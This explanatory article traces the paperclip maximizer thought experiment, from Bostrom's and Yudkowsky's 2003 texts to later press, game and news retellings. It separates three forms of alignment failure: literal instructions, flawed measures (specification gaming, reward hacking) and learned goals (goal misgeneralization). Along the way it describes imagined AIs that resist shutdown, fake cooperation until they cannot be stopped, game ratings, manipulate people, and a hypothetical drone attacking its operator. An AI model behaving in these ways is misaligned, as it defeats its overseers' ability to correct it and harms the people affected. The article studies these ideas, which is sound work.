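# The paperclip maximizer and the dispute over whether it misrepresents AI risk research

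## The example and the three worries it is used to express

The paperclip maximizer is an imagined artificial intelligence (AI), far more capable than people, whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky both wrote about such a machine in 2003, and it has become the best-known illustration of how an AI might destroy humanity without malice. The example belongs to AI safety research, particularly work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers or users intend.

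Many people encounter the paperclip example before any of the research, and some reject the research because the example looks absurd. Researchers often answer that they do not believe the popular version of the story. Other critics reply that the field once argued this way, or that it still relies on the crude story. The dispute is hard to judge because people are often talking about different things. They use the same few sentences about paperclips to express three separate worries about AI. When they complain that the example misrepresents the field, or that the field misrepresents itself, they can mean at least four things.

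### The story and the two claims behind it

In the usual telling, the machine starts with ordinary production. It then improves its own design, because a more capable machine makes more paperclips, and it resists attempts to switch it off, because a machine that is off makes none. Eventually it converts the Earth and a growing part of space into paperclips and paperclip factories. In TDWI's *The Thought Experiment Behind AI Alignment* (2026), a recent version for data professionals, the raw material eventually includes the atoms of human bodies, although the machine is not hostile to humans. TDWI adds that the example is not meant to predict that anyone will build a machine whose literal goal is paperclips.

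Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry in an online reference work, uses "paperclips" to stand for any arrangement of matter that people would find worthless even on a very broad view of what has value. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment researchers, says the example was chosen because nobody is likely to build a machine that maximizes paperclips, and because paperclips carry none of the emotional load of curing cancer or winning wars.

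*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) sets out the two claims that connect making paperclips to catastrophe. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. A brilliant planner could in principle have no goal except counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means, so the thesis leaves open whether such a planner would be fully rational. He also grants some limits. For instance, a very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns only what is possible, so on its own it gives no reason to expect that the systems people build will have strange goals.

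The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, such as resources and survival. A machine that calculates digits of pi and a machine that makes paperclips can both achieve more if they keep running, so each has a reason to avoid shutdown even if neither values survival for its own sake. Each also has a reason to stop people from altering its goal, since an altered machine would calculate fewer digits or make fewer paperclips. Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as an agent that changes its own goals so others can trust it to keep a bargain.

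Both claims apply most easily to a consequentialist agent, which in this literature means a system that picks actions by searching for those that bring about a preferred future. How far real AI systems fit that description is disputed. Neither claim explains how a machine would come to have paperclips as its goal, and the people who tell the story disagree about that.

### One customer-service system, three ways to go wrong

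Suppose a company puts an AI system in charge of customer service and wants it to keep customers satisfied.

In the literal-instruction version of the worry, someone gives an AI a trivial task and it follows the instruction literally, whatever the consequences. For example, a manager types "keep every customer satisfied, whatever it takes," and the system refunds every purchase until the company is bankrupt. A far more capable system sedates the customers so that they never complain again. The manager's order was careless, but the system is also at fault for following her words when any employee would have followed her evident meaning. A post on the discussion site LessWrong, *The flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment*, tells the paperclip story this way. John asks an AI named Mary for as many paperclips as she can get. Mary drains his bank account, trades Bitcoin for more money,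 opens factories, and kills everyone who might turn her off before the job is done.

The post objects that this telling makes Mary sound like an evil genie who might have served John perfectly well if he had worded his wish more carefully. The objection is fair. If the danger lay in the wording, better wording would remove it. A reader can also reasonably ask why a machine able to outwit all of humanity could not work out what John meant.

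The manager's sentence is an objective, which is something a system is told to achieve or scored on in training. Much of a modern system's behavior comes from objectives its designers set before a manager gives it instructions. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the system tries actions and receives a number called a reward, and training makes the actions that earned more reward more likely. The reward for a customer-service system might be the number of stars a customer gives it after a conversation.

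In the flawed-measure version, designers aim at something sensible but score it imperfectly, and strong optimization exploits the gap. The company cannot observe satisfaction directly, so it scores the system on customers' star ratings, which seems reasonable. But the system can raise its average without satisfying anyone. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes one way this can happen. The company instructs the system to send every customer a rating link, and the system omits the link more often when the customer is angry. A more capable system would have more options, such as pressuring customers for five stars or opening fake accounts to award them. Nobody gave a foolish order, and the system need not have misunderstood anything. It could accurately represent what the company wanted and still pursue high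 ratings, because training reinforced those.

Researchers call this specification gaming: a system scores well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, compare it to a student who gets the marks by copying another student's homework instead of learning the material. In one of their examples, designers wanted a simulated robot arm to put a red block on top of a blue one, but rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the red block over. Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification, not the learning algorithm, which did what it was designed to do. They add that a better algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss, so a small error in the specification can matter more as systems improve.

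When the score is a training reward, people also speak of reward hacking. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that some writers use the term only for what happens during training, while others apply it to any exploitation of an evaluation, including by a finished system in use.

The literal-instruction and flawed-measure versions are easy to confuse because in both, people specify the wrong thing, and there are surely cases in between. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes specification gaming as a gap between "what we say" and "what we mean," which fits both the manager's careless order and the star ratings. The difference matters because the flawed-measure version needs no carelessness. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives the example of a website's recommendation algorithm. Its designers want people to find content they value, but they score the algorithm on engagement, which is easy to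 count. A company that notices the problem can look for a better measure, but this is much harder than rewording a sentence, and the next measure may also differ from what the designers want.

Suppose both faults are removed. Nobody gives a careless order, and the company pays reviewers to follow up every training case, so the system earns reward only when it has solved the customer's problem. Suppose also that nearly every complaint during training came from someone with a broken kettle, and that a new kettle solved the problem each time. A system that aims to solve the customer's problem and one that aims to get customers to accept replacements would earn the same reward in these cases. Later the company discovers that the kettles overheat, and customers want refunds. If training happened to produce the system that aims at replacements, it will use all the skill it acquired in training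 to keep talking customers into accepting dangerous kettles.

This is the learned-goal version of the worry, that training leaves an AI with goals nobody chose even when the instruction or score was reasonable. The score was right in every case the reviewers checked, so the fault lies in how training selects a system. Training selects for behavior in the cases it includes, and several different goals can produce the same behavior in those cases. More varied training cases would help, but only if someone thought to include them.

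Goal misgeneralization is the technical name for what happens when a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one intended. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) give the example of a language model that sees ten worked problems, each with two unknown values that it must ask the user for. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asks "What's 6?" before answering. It can still do the arithmetic, but it has learned to ask a question first. Shah and colleagues attribute a goal to a system when its behavior can be described as carrying out that goal well, without requiring any inner desire. They exclude systems that merely break down. A customer-service system that answers complaints with gibberish, for example, has lost its competence and is usually less dangerous than one that competently pursues the wrong goal. *The Alignment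 Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that making a system better at planning can make goal misgeneralization worse, since the system then plans more competently toward the wrong goal.

Developers begin training a language model with imitative learning, in which the model learns to predict what people would write or do. At that stage the model is scored on how accurately it predicts, which does not directly specify any aim for it to pursue in the world, so nobody can tell from reading the objective what goals, if any, the model has after this and the later stages of training.

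Outer alignment means that the objective captures what the designers want, and inner alignment means that the trained system actually pursues that objective. The star ratings are a failure of outer alignment, and the kettles are a failure of inner alignment. Shah and colleagues describe outer misalignment as a mismatch between the designers' wishes and the blueprint they train with, and inner misalignment as a mismatch between that blueprint and the system's behavior. The terms come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced ML Systems*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, which defined inner alignment more narrowly, for trained systems that themselves search for options that do well by some internal objective. Later writers often drop that condition. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a single system can fail in both ways, as when the company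 scores ratings although it wants satisfaction, and then gets a system that pursues neither.

All three versions can end in a world full of paperclips. In the first, someone asked for paperclips. In the second, someone wanted, say, a well-run factory and measured that by the number of paperclips it made. In the third, nobody mentioned paperclips, and the AI acquired the goal by accident during training. According to the Alignment Forum, many readers thought the example was about an AI told to make paperclips, but Yudkowsky has since said he meant a failure of inner alignment. The site now calls the machine a "squiggle maximizer," after tiny molecular shapes that nobody would think to request.

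### Four complaints

The most common complaint is that popular accounts misstate what researchers think. Checking this means comparing articles, games and explainers with what researchers have written and said in surveys and interviews. One garbled article is weak evidence, because the complaint is about typical accounts. A retelling can also leave things out without being false. For example, the story of John and Mary explains the learned-goal version poorly, but it does convey the orthogonality thesis.

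An almost opposite complaint is that researchers do hold the crude view and journalists have reported it accurately. Surveys and interviews can help test this complaint too, as can the researchers' own arguments. A mention of paperclips in a paper is not enough to show that its author holds the crude view, since the example may not be essential to the argument. A better test is whether the argument still holds without assuming a machine that obeys instructions literally. The field is large enough that each complaint could be true of different people in it.

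Some critics charge that the field changed its argument without saying so, moving from careless instructions to learned goals once the older story became embarrassing. Because researchers often revise their arguments for legitimate reasons, these critics have to show both that the argument changed and that its proponents failed to acknowledge the change. Only texts with known dates can settle this, and experiments on present-day systems don't help. Yudkowsky's later account of what he meant is evidence, but the wording he and others used at the time is better evidence.

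The final complaint is that even the careful version is wrong. Unlike the other three, it is about AI rather than what anyone said. A critic who shows that no intelligent machine would obey a careless order to the letter has answered the literal-instruction version but not the kettle problem. A researcher who shows that newspapers garbled the story has not yet given a reason to believe the original. Opinion is divided, and surveys can measure the split. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the research, some experts find it plausible that people could lose control of AI with consequences as severe as extinction. Others think such outcomes implausible for reasons unrelated to the paperclip example, because they expect AI never to gain the necessary capabilities or expect monitoring to catch dangerous behavior in time.

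Researchers can use philosophical and mathematical argument to work out what would follow if a system had certain properties, and they can use experiments and the record of deployed systems to check whether real systems have them. An experiment might well show that training sometimes leaves a system with a goal nobody chose. The further claim that a far more capable system would pursue such a goal to the point of catastrophe also requires the instrumental convergence thesis and some reason to think that the people in charge would fail to stop the system.

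## What the authors of the example wrote

### Two texts from 2003

The earliest known use of the paperclip example is in a message that Yudkowsky sent on 11 March 2003 to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people enthusiastic about future technology. He wrote that he would be less disturbed if he expected hostile AIs to have any of the qualities under discussion beyond "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips." He added that the project seems stupid to people only because they judge it using the whole of human morality.

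Yudkowsky's point was about how contingent human values are. A mind could be superb at planning and find nothing odd in a universe of paperclips. Bostrom published this idea nine years later as the orthogonality thesis. In the passage people usually quote, Yudkowsky does not explain how the AI came by its goal. The passage fits equally well whether somebody typed the goal in, a team scored the AI badly, or training went wrong.

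Two months later, Yudkowsky said more in a reply to Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin who had criticized the safety guidelines of Yudkowsky's organization, the Singularity Institute. Hibbard thought corporations and governments would give AIs selfish values unless the public forced them not to. In the reply, *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Yudkowsky, 2003), dated 10 May, Yudkowsky objected that people who believe "AIs just do what they're told" will worry about who gets to do the telling. He expected such people to destroy the world by accident, "because the AI would not hear what they thought they had said." The scary part, for him, was "someone getting the definitions *wrong*." This is hard to reconcile with a simple story about obedient machines, but it fits the flawed-measure version fairly well, since the designers define something sensible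 and the definition turns out to mean something else.

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) mentions paperclips twice. One mention is in a list of ways in which artificial minds might differ from human ones. Bostrom writes that a superintelligence could have a goal that is "completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible," and could resist any attempt to change it. He considers it just as possible that a superintelligence would serve humanity with no wish to rebel. Here he claims only that both kinds of mind could exist.

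Bostrom returns to paperclips when he discusses what could go wrong. A well-meaning team of programmers might make "a big mistake in designing its goal system," and the resulting machine might turn the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. He doesn't describe the mistake. Unlike in the story of John and Mary, nobody in the passage asks for paperclips, but the fault still lies in what the designers built into the machine. Researchers would now call that a failure of outer alignment. It is closest to the flawed-measure version, although "a big mistake" could be much cruder than scoring a system on star ratings. Bostrom also doesn't suggest that the goal emerges in training. He recommends giving a superintelligence an explicit top goal, because a machine with a clearly identified goal would have no reason to change it.

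Bostrom proposes asking the superintelligence to work out "the real intention of our request," so that clumsy wording would do less harm. He probably wouldn't have suggested this if he thought such machines were bound to take people literally, although two pages later he sounds like someone warning about genies: "We need to be careful about what we wish for from a superintelligence." He also calls the paper a "cartoonish sketch" of a few ideas and ends by recommending that people build superintelligence, with great care, as soon as possible, so his two remarks about paperclips are hard to read as a forecast.

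Yudkowsky's message predates the conference by more than four months, but that doesn't settle who used the example first, because Bostrom must have written his paper some time before he presented it. Bostrom cites two of Yudkowsky's works but credits nobody with the paperclips. Yudkowsky said on Sam Harris's podcast in 2018 that, as far as he knew, the example was his. In February 2023 he offered $200 for an even earlier message in which, as he remembered it, people lose control of an AI's goal and the most efficient way to satisfy the new goal is to make tiny molecules shaped like paperclips. No such message seems to have turned up. If one did, it might show that his paperclips had stood for something like the learned-goal version from the start.

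### Smiling faces and a chess robot

The next year, Yudkowsky was discussing on another mailing list whether distant copies of an AI could keep the same goal. Keith Henson, another member, suggested that a paperclip-making AI might reflect on what paperclips are for and move on to report covers. Yudkowsky replied in *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics* (Yudkowsky, 2004) that this would not matter to a mind that wants only paperclips. He wrote that anyone who wants something else "should not build a paperclip optimization process, of course."

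Here the goal is something a builder chooses to put in, or at least should have known to leave out. Yudkowsky also guessed that Henson had in mind an algorithm such as "reinforcement on neural nets," which does not cleanly separate what a system knows from what it is trying to achieve. The learned-goal version is mostly about systems of that kind, while Yudkowsky's own example assumed a design that keeps the two separate. He made the remark in passing, so it is weak evidence, but it counts against the claim that his paperclips always stood for a goal nobody meant to install.

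Yudkowsky came much closer to the learned-goal version with a different example. Hibbard had proposed in 2001 that designers could build AIs to recognize human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and to value it. Yudkowsky attacked the proposal in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter for a 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited. In his example, programmers train an AI with pictures of smiling people to show it what it should bring about. While the AI is weak, it can get more smiles only by pleasing people, so it behaves well and the programmers are satisfied. Once it can build things atom by atom, it might instead fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces, if those match what it learned to count as a smile.

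Hibbard's *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) responded to a draft of the chapter. He complained that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework that separates a system's motives from its means of achieving them, with one particular kind of neural network. He also thought the example was absurd, arguing that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recognizer that read faces better than people do and would not be fooled by tiny molecular pictures.

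Yudkowsky (2008), in *Magical Categories*, quotes that last objection and replies that any computer can detect that a photograph of a smiling woman differs from a molecular smiley face. The difficulty is deciding whether the molecular smiley face counts as a smile in the sense the programmers cared about. Their photographs don't settle this because none of them shows a molecular smiley face, so more than one category fits the examples. Yudkowsky concludes that the problem is "one of communication," because people have to convey boundaries such as "good" that no set of training data can fully mark out.

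There are two separate faults in this example. The first is that smiles are a poor measure of happiness, and the Alignment Forum entry on the paperclip maximizer now presents the case this way, with smiles as a "proxy for human happiness." The second is that even if the programmers had wanted smiles and labeled every photograph correctly, the AI could still have learned a category that matched the photographs but also included molecular smiley faces. This is much like the customer-service system that learned to hand out replacement kettles. So by 2008 Yudkowsky had published something close to the learned-goal version, with tiny molecular faces instead of paperclips. He may later have confused the two examples in his memory.

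Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives*, also from 2008, is about what an AI would do with a goal, wherever the goal came from. Omohundro, a computer scientist, begins with a robot built to play chess. He argues that, without special precautions, it will resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. He calls such tendencies "drives," meaning that a goal-seeking system will have them unless its designers counteract them.

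In Omohundro's example, the designers wanted a robot that wins at chess and built one that would do anything to win. His argument would apply equally to a robot that had become obsessed with chess by accident, as long as it planned far enough ahead and nothing else it valued held it back. A quick reader could miss this and take the example for the literal-instruction version with chess in place of paperclips. Bostrom built on Omohundro's work when he wrote about instrumental convergence in 2012.

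### The factory in *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these ideas to a much larger audience. One way he thinks a superintelligence could go wrong is "perverse instantiation," in which it satisfies the criteria of its goal but violates the intentions of the programmers who defined it. Muehlhauser (2012) had already borrowed the phrase from Bostrom's then-forthcoming work to describe machines whose rules of behavior had unintended consequences.

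Bostrom illustrates perverse instantiation with a series of failed repairs. An AI with the goal of making people smile paralyzes their faces into permanent grins. When the programmers forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles. When they change the goal to making people happy, it implants electrodes in people's pleasure centers. Bostrom's point is roughly that each repair is a sensible response to the previous failure.

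Because Bostrom gives each goal as a short English phrase, the AI can easily look like a genie that twists people's words. He anticipates the objection that the AI would know nobody meant electrodes. It may understand that perfectly well, he writes, but its goal is to make people happy as its code defines happiness, not to do what the programmers meant. It would take an interest in what they meant only where that was useful, for instance to seem cooperative until they could no longer stop it. The trouble is the flawed measure the programmers wrote, not a misunderstanding by the AI. Bostrom's AI built to maximize its own reward signal also has a flawed measure, since it takes control of the signal and then has no further use for the tasks it was supposed to do.

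Bostrom uses the paperclips as an example of "infrastructure profusion," his name for an AI turning much of the reachable universe into equipment for pursuing some goal. His AI manages production in a factory, and someone has given it the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible. This is much closer to the popular story than anything he or Yudkowsky had written in 2003, because it has a factory, someone who wanted paperclips, and an AI that makes far too many.

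Bostrom also considers a goal of making at least one million paperclips, since people might object that nobody would ask for an unlimited number. An AI with this goal might keep going after it has made a million. Suppose it assigns a value of 1 to success and 0 to failure, and values nothing else. The expected value of any action is then the probability of success, *p*. A sensible agent never becomes completely certain that it has succeeded, because it might have miscounted or its sensors might be faulty. If making more paperclips raises *p* from 0.999999 to 0.9999991, continuing is better than stopping, because the calculation gives no weight to the steel and energy used or the inconvenience to everyone else.

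Asking for exactly one million paperclips doesn't help much. The AI no longer has a reason to make extra ones, but it can keep recounting them and building better instruments and computers to be more certain of the total. Bostrom argues that telling it to settle for a 95 percent chance of success doesn't solve the problem either, because taking over the planet also meets that standard and the goal gives the AI no reason to prefer a less drastic plan. He leaves open whether a solution exists, but says people can much more easily convince themselves they have found one than actually do so.

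In Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, an AI receives a trivial order to make a million paperclips and carries it out whatever the consequences. Critics who say the field once argued from the literal-instruction version can therefore cite the most influential book on the subject. But Bostrom's machine needn't be stupid or literal-minded. It keeps counting the paperclips because it values only success, and a more carefully worded order would not change that unless it gave the machine something else to value.

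Elsewhere in the book he gives another reason to expect such strange goals. Human values are hard to write as code, whereas a goal like counting digits of pi is easy, so a team in a hurry to get its AI working might install something simple and pointless. This explains how an AI could end up with a worthless goal even if nobody values paperclips, but the programmers still choose the goal.

### The correction and the renaming

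Arbital's entry on the paperclip maximizer, written by Yudkowsky and others, defines it as an agent that always prefers whichever action it expects to lead to more paperclips. The entry does not explain where the preference came from. In a separate entry on the word "paperclip," the writers complain that the press has sometimes distorted the idea into a story about an AI that runs a paperclip factory and takes over the universe. They write that a "paperclip" is not "an explicit goal somebody foolishly gave an AI" and need not be a goal people could understand.

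The factory and the person who gives the AI its goal both appear in *Superintelligence*, though some journalists surely did garble the idea. Arbital's account of the proper meaning is broader than inner alignment. Its central cases are an AI that "did not stably preserve" the goal its makers thought it had, and one with "a poorly specified value learning rule." The first sounds like the learned-goal version, but the second is closer to the flawed-measure version because the mistake is in what the designers wrote.

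Yudkowsky has explained what he meant in several ways. In December 2018 he described an "utter alignment failure" that leaves the AI with a goal that seems random to people and that it can satisfy using the fewest resources by making tiny structures resembling paperclips. In another account, the lesson was that a superintelligence might most want a state of the world that people would find almost worthless "even from the most cosmopolitan standpoint." He contrasted this with the popular idea that the first powerful AI might turn up in a paperclip factory and mechanically carry out its orders. On 27 October 2022, he wrote on Twitter that the example had been about inner alignment. When people replied with the usual version, he said this was exactly the misunderstanding he was complaining about and called the lesson they drew from it "false and not valuable."

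By April 2023, editors of the Alignment Forum entry had renamed it "squiggle maximizer." Its edit history shows that the entry first credited Bostrom with the idea, then traced it to conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and finally credited Yudkowsky alone. One editor added a historical note that stated as fact that "the originally intended lesson was of inner alignment failure," then later amended it to the more accurate "Yudkowsky has since stated." The renamed entry still describes the end of the world in Bostrom's words, with the Earth and then "increasing portions of space" becoming "paperclip manufacturing facilities."

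Nobody could have called it inner alignment in 2003, because Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term in 2019, but there is decent evidence that Yudkowsky had the idea before the term existed. Besides *Magical Categories*, he wrote essays in 2007 about how natural selection favored whatever helped people to reproduce, and produced people who care about love, food and music for their own sake. Alignment researchers now regularly explain inner alignment with this example of an optimizing process that rewards one thing and creates minds that want others.

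No known early text connects this idea to paperclips. In March 2003 Yudkowsky left the origin of the goal open, and in February 2004 he wrote as if someone would build it in. His December 2018 explanation came before the term "inner alignment" but fifteen years after the example. His account about nearly worthless outcomes fits the 2003 message best, and it concerns the orthogonality thesis. He may well be remembering his intentions correctly, but readers who came away with another lesson didn't misread anything he is known to have published about paperclips at the time. His intentions also can't settle what Bostrom meant when he wrote about the programmers' big mistake and the factory.

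### Did the arguments shift?

People inside and close to the field had already raised the more general charge that its arguments had changed. Tom Adamczewski, in *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), pointed out that the early case depended heavily on a sudden jump in capability. Bostrom had suggested in 2003 that going from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take "days rather than years," and that the first superintelligence might have no rivals. On that assumption, one mistake in the goal could be fatal, because nobody would have a chance to correct it. By 2019 many researchers expected slower progress, with many AI systems and many chances to fix them. They still thought AI was dangerous, but Adamczewski thought they had not yet explained their newer reasons as carefully as Bostrom had explained the old ones.

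Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the institute Bostrom directed in Oxford, voiced a similar worry in *How Sure Are We About This AI Stuff?* (2019). He thought people were making large decisions about their careers and money based on arguments that few had written up in detail and fewer had examined critically. Richard Ngo, in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), counted six different arguments, so two people could both think AI safety was important for almost entirely different reasons. One argument concerned the danger of machines that maximize a simple goal, while others concerned the difficulty of getting any chosen goal into an AI, deliberate misuse, and the size of the changes AI might bring.

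Suspicion is reasonable here, because people who give up a premise and keep the conclusion may never have been convinced by the premise. But they may instead have found better reasons for something they were right about, as happens often enough in science.

Joe Carlsmith, who restated the case at length in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), has replied that the basic argument has not changed. The argument is that highly capable systems that plan toward goals may end up with goals people did not intend. Many such goals would give them reason to seek power, and they might get enough of it that people could not take it back. His version does not require a sudden jump in capability or a machine with one simple goal. Carlsmith is right in the sense that all the main parts of this argument are in Omohundro's paper and Bostrom's early work.

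But the parts that did change affect how likely the danger is. Even if Bostrom was right that hurried programmers would write simple and worthless goals into their machines, that gives us little reason to think that training a neural network on sensible examples will produce a bad goal. That claim needs its own evidence. The remedies also differ. A team worried about badly written goals can work on writing better ones, but even a perfectly written goal might not be enough if the problem is what training produces.

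A narrower dispute is over whether Yudkowsky quietly changed his mind about what an AI would understand. His line in *Magical Categories* about a problem of communication suggests that the AI goes wrong because it never learns what "good" means. He and his colleagues have since tended to stress that a superintelligence would know what people want and not care. However, in the discussion below the same 2008 post, Yudkowsky wrote that a hostile AI's models of human moral reasoning would be "highly empirically accurate," since it would need them to manipulate people. He thought it would have no reason to work out what people would value if they knew all the facts and had long enough to reflect. So he held both views in 2008, but the emphasis has changed since then. If AIs easily learned the meaning of "good" from examples, that would remove his worry that they won't understand it, but not his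 worry that they won't care about it.

The accusation of hiding the change and rewriting history fits the first version of the Alignment Forum's historical note much better than it fits the field, and the editor who added that note later corrected it. Adamczewski, Garfinkel and Ngo all published their doubts openly, and Ngo was working on AI safety himself. Hubinger and colleagues presented inner alignment as a separate problem from writing down the right objective, and did not claim that everyone had meant it all along.

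## How the press, games and explainers retold it

After Bostrom described the paperclip factory in a widely read book, bloggers, reporters and game designers began retelling the story in their own ways. Comparing the versions on four points helps show how fair each one is: who gives the machine its goal, what goes wrong, whether the teller presents the story as a forecast or an illustration, and who gets credit for it.

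### A handwriting robot and a clicking game

One of the most detailed popular versions replaces the paperclips with handwritten notes. *The AI Revolution* (Urban, 2015), a long essay on the blog Wait But Why, tells the story of Turry, a robot arm that a small startup builds to write marketing notes by hand. Turry writes "We love our customers" repeatedly and photographs each note, and an automatic check rates it good or bad by comparing it with samples of human handwriting. The engineers give Turry the goal of writing and testing as many notes as possible, as quickly as possible, and continuing to improve. They break a company rule and connect Turry to the internet for an hour. Turry then tricks people into helping it build tiny machines, which release a poison gas a month later and kill everyone on Earth. Afterward, Turry covers the planet with stacks of notes and sends out probes to write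 more of them elsewhere.

Urban explains much of the theory well. He tells readers that nobody warning about AI has an evil robot in mind. Turry kills people because they might switch it off or change its goal, and because their atoms are useful, which is instrumental convergence. It still cares about the same note at the end, and here Urban credits Bostrom with the orthogonality thesis. But he writes that an AI's motivation is "whatever we programmed its motivation to be," which rules out the learned-goal version. That is a pity, because Turry could have learned from the ratings to pursue something that merely correlated with good handwriting, without anyone typing in a goal.

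Urban made Turry up, but he presents the story as more than an illustration, calling it "the exact kind of scenario Hawking, Musk, Gates, and Bostrom are terrified of." That description is reasonable for Bostrom, but Urban quotes the other three only on the danger in general, and none of them mentions a machine with a trivial goal in those quotes.

People inside the field also helped spread this version, which some researchers dislike. In June 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an organization concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, recommended the essay to its readers. Guan (2015), in *Wait But Why*, called it "a perfect primer for the layperson."

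Frank Lantz, the creator of the browser game *Universal Paperclips* (2017), wrote that "you play an AI who makes paperclips," according to *Bostrom's Basilisk*, a review on the digital art site Rhizome. The player begins by clicking a button to make paperclips one at a time, then buys equipment to speed up production and plays the stock market to pay for more. Later the player releases "HypnoDrones," which bring the human population under the AI's control, and self-copying probes that turn the rest of the universe into paperclips.

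The player adopts the goal of making paperclips with the first click, so the game doesn't need to explain where the goal came from. Nothing goes wrong from the player's point of view, because taking over the world is just the next upgrade. A player who releases the drones because they are the quickest way to get more paperclips probably understands instrumental convergence as well as most readers of Bostrom do.

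Reviewers drew different lessons from the game. Rhizome endorses a reading of the paperclip example as "a horror story about accumulation" and faults Bostrom for ignoring the economic system behind the race to build AI. In *Can AI Hopes Beat AI Horrors and Live Up To AI Hypes?* (2023), Chirag Shah also connects the example to the habit of making every process more efficient, which he traces to the industrial revolution. Both interpretations go beyond what Bostrom wrote without misreporting him.

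Business Insider's *A seemingly benign viral game about paperclips* treats the game as a warning about AI and quotes Bostrom's 2003 passage about the programmers' big mistake. Just before the quotation, the writer says such a machine "might not realize" how much harm it was doing. That idea isn't in the quoted passage, and in *Superintelligence* Bostrom's AI may understand exactly what people wanted. Readers who remember the writer's explanation better than the quotation will think the danger comes from the machine's stupidity.

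### The drone that never turned on its operator

In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference about a drone ordered to find and destroy missile sites. A human operator had the final say on each attack. Training had reinforced the drone for destroying the sites, so when the operator refused permission, the drone attacked the operator. The news site Verdict quotes Hamilton as saying that the drone "got its points by killing that threat." According to the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Hamilton said that after the drone was trained not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communication tower the operator was using.

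In its written highlights of the conference, the Society reported that all this had happened in "one simulated test." The programmer Simon Willison (2023) copied the passage to his blog on 1 June, and the story spread quickly online. The next day the Society added a correction, which Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reproduces. Hamilton now said he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson also denied that the service had run any such simulation. The web address of PC Gamer's *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all* still includes the claim that the drone killed its simulated operator.

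Presenting a hypothetical as an event is a serious distortion, and someone who missed the correction might still believe that the Air Force had watched this happen. But the story illustrates the flawed-measure version fairly well. The drone earned points for destroying missile sites and at first lost none for killing its operator. When the trainers began deducting points for that, it found another loophole, much as Bostrom's AI moves from people's facial muscles to their brains. Hamilton stood by this part of the story, saying that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that it was "a plausible outcome." He may be right, but an imagined test provides no evidence about how real drones behave.

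The mistake also began with an officer and a professional society rather than with reporters, though reporters can fairly be criticized for not checking a dramatic claim.

### Paper clips in the news

In September 2026, researchers at AI companies warned publicly about extinction, giving reporters a new reason to explain how AI might kill everyone. An Associated Press article, which ABC News ran as *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), opens with ways AI bots could wipe out humanity: designing an unstoppable disease, starting a nuclear war, or turning the whole Earth into paper clip factories, "as one thought experiment goes."

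The reporters label the thought experiment correctly, but they list it with two dangers that analysts study as practical possibilities. They cite a RAND report in which analysts judged AI unable "at present" to cause the use of nuclear weapons, because of safeguards in the command systems. The analysts also expected people, not AI acting alone, to carry out an attack with an engineered disease. Nobody could usefully assess paper clip factories this way, because Bostrom did not offer them as a forecast. Their opening sentence also leaves out who wanted the paper clips, so a reader new to the idea has little chance of guessing what it is supposed to illustrate.

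Further down, the reporters describe "misalignment" as AI models acting without human authorization, coordinating with other models or evading oversight. This description covers some of the imagined paperclip machine's behavior, such as resisting shutdown, but leaves out why a machine would behave that way, which the example was meant to help explain. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), from the same month, divides the danger more simply into people using powerful AI as a weapon and people losing control of it. Loss of control is vague, but it covers both the flawed-measure and learned-goal versions.

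On 5 December 2026 the website Live Science published *AI's 'King Midas' problem*, an excerpt from *God AI*, a book by the AI researcher Toby Walsh. Walsh (2026) borrows the legend of the king who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. Live Science's introduction gives the literal-instruction version of the problem, in which "a poorly thought out prompt" leads an advanced AI to disaster. A prompt is what a user types into a finished system, so a reader who sees only the introduction will think that careless users cause the danger and that developers can do little about it except teach people to write better prompts. Editors usually write these summaries, so the wording may not be Walsh's.

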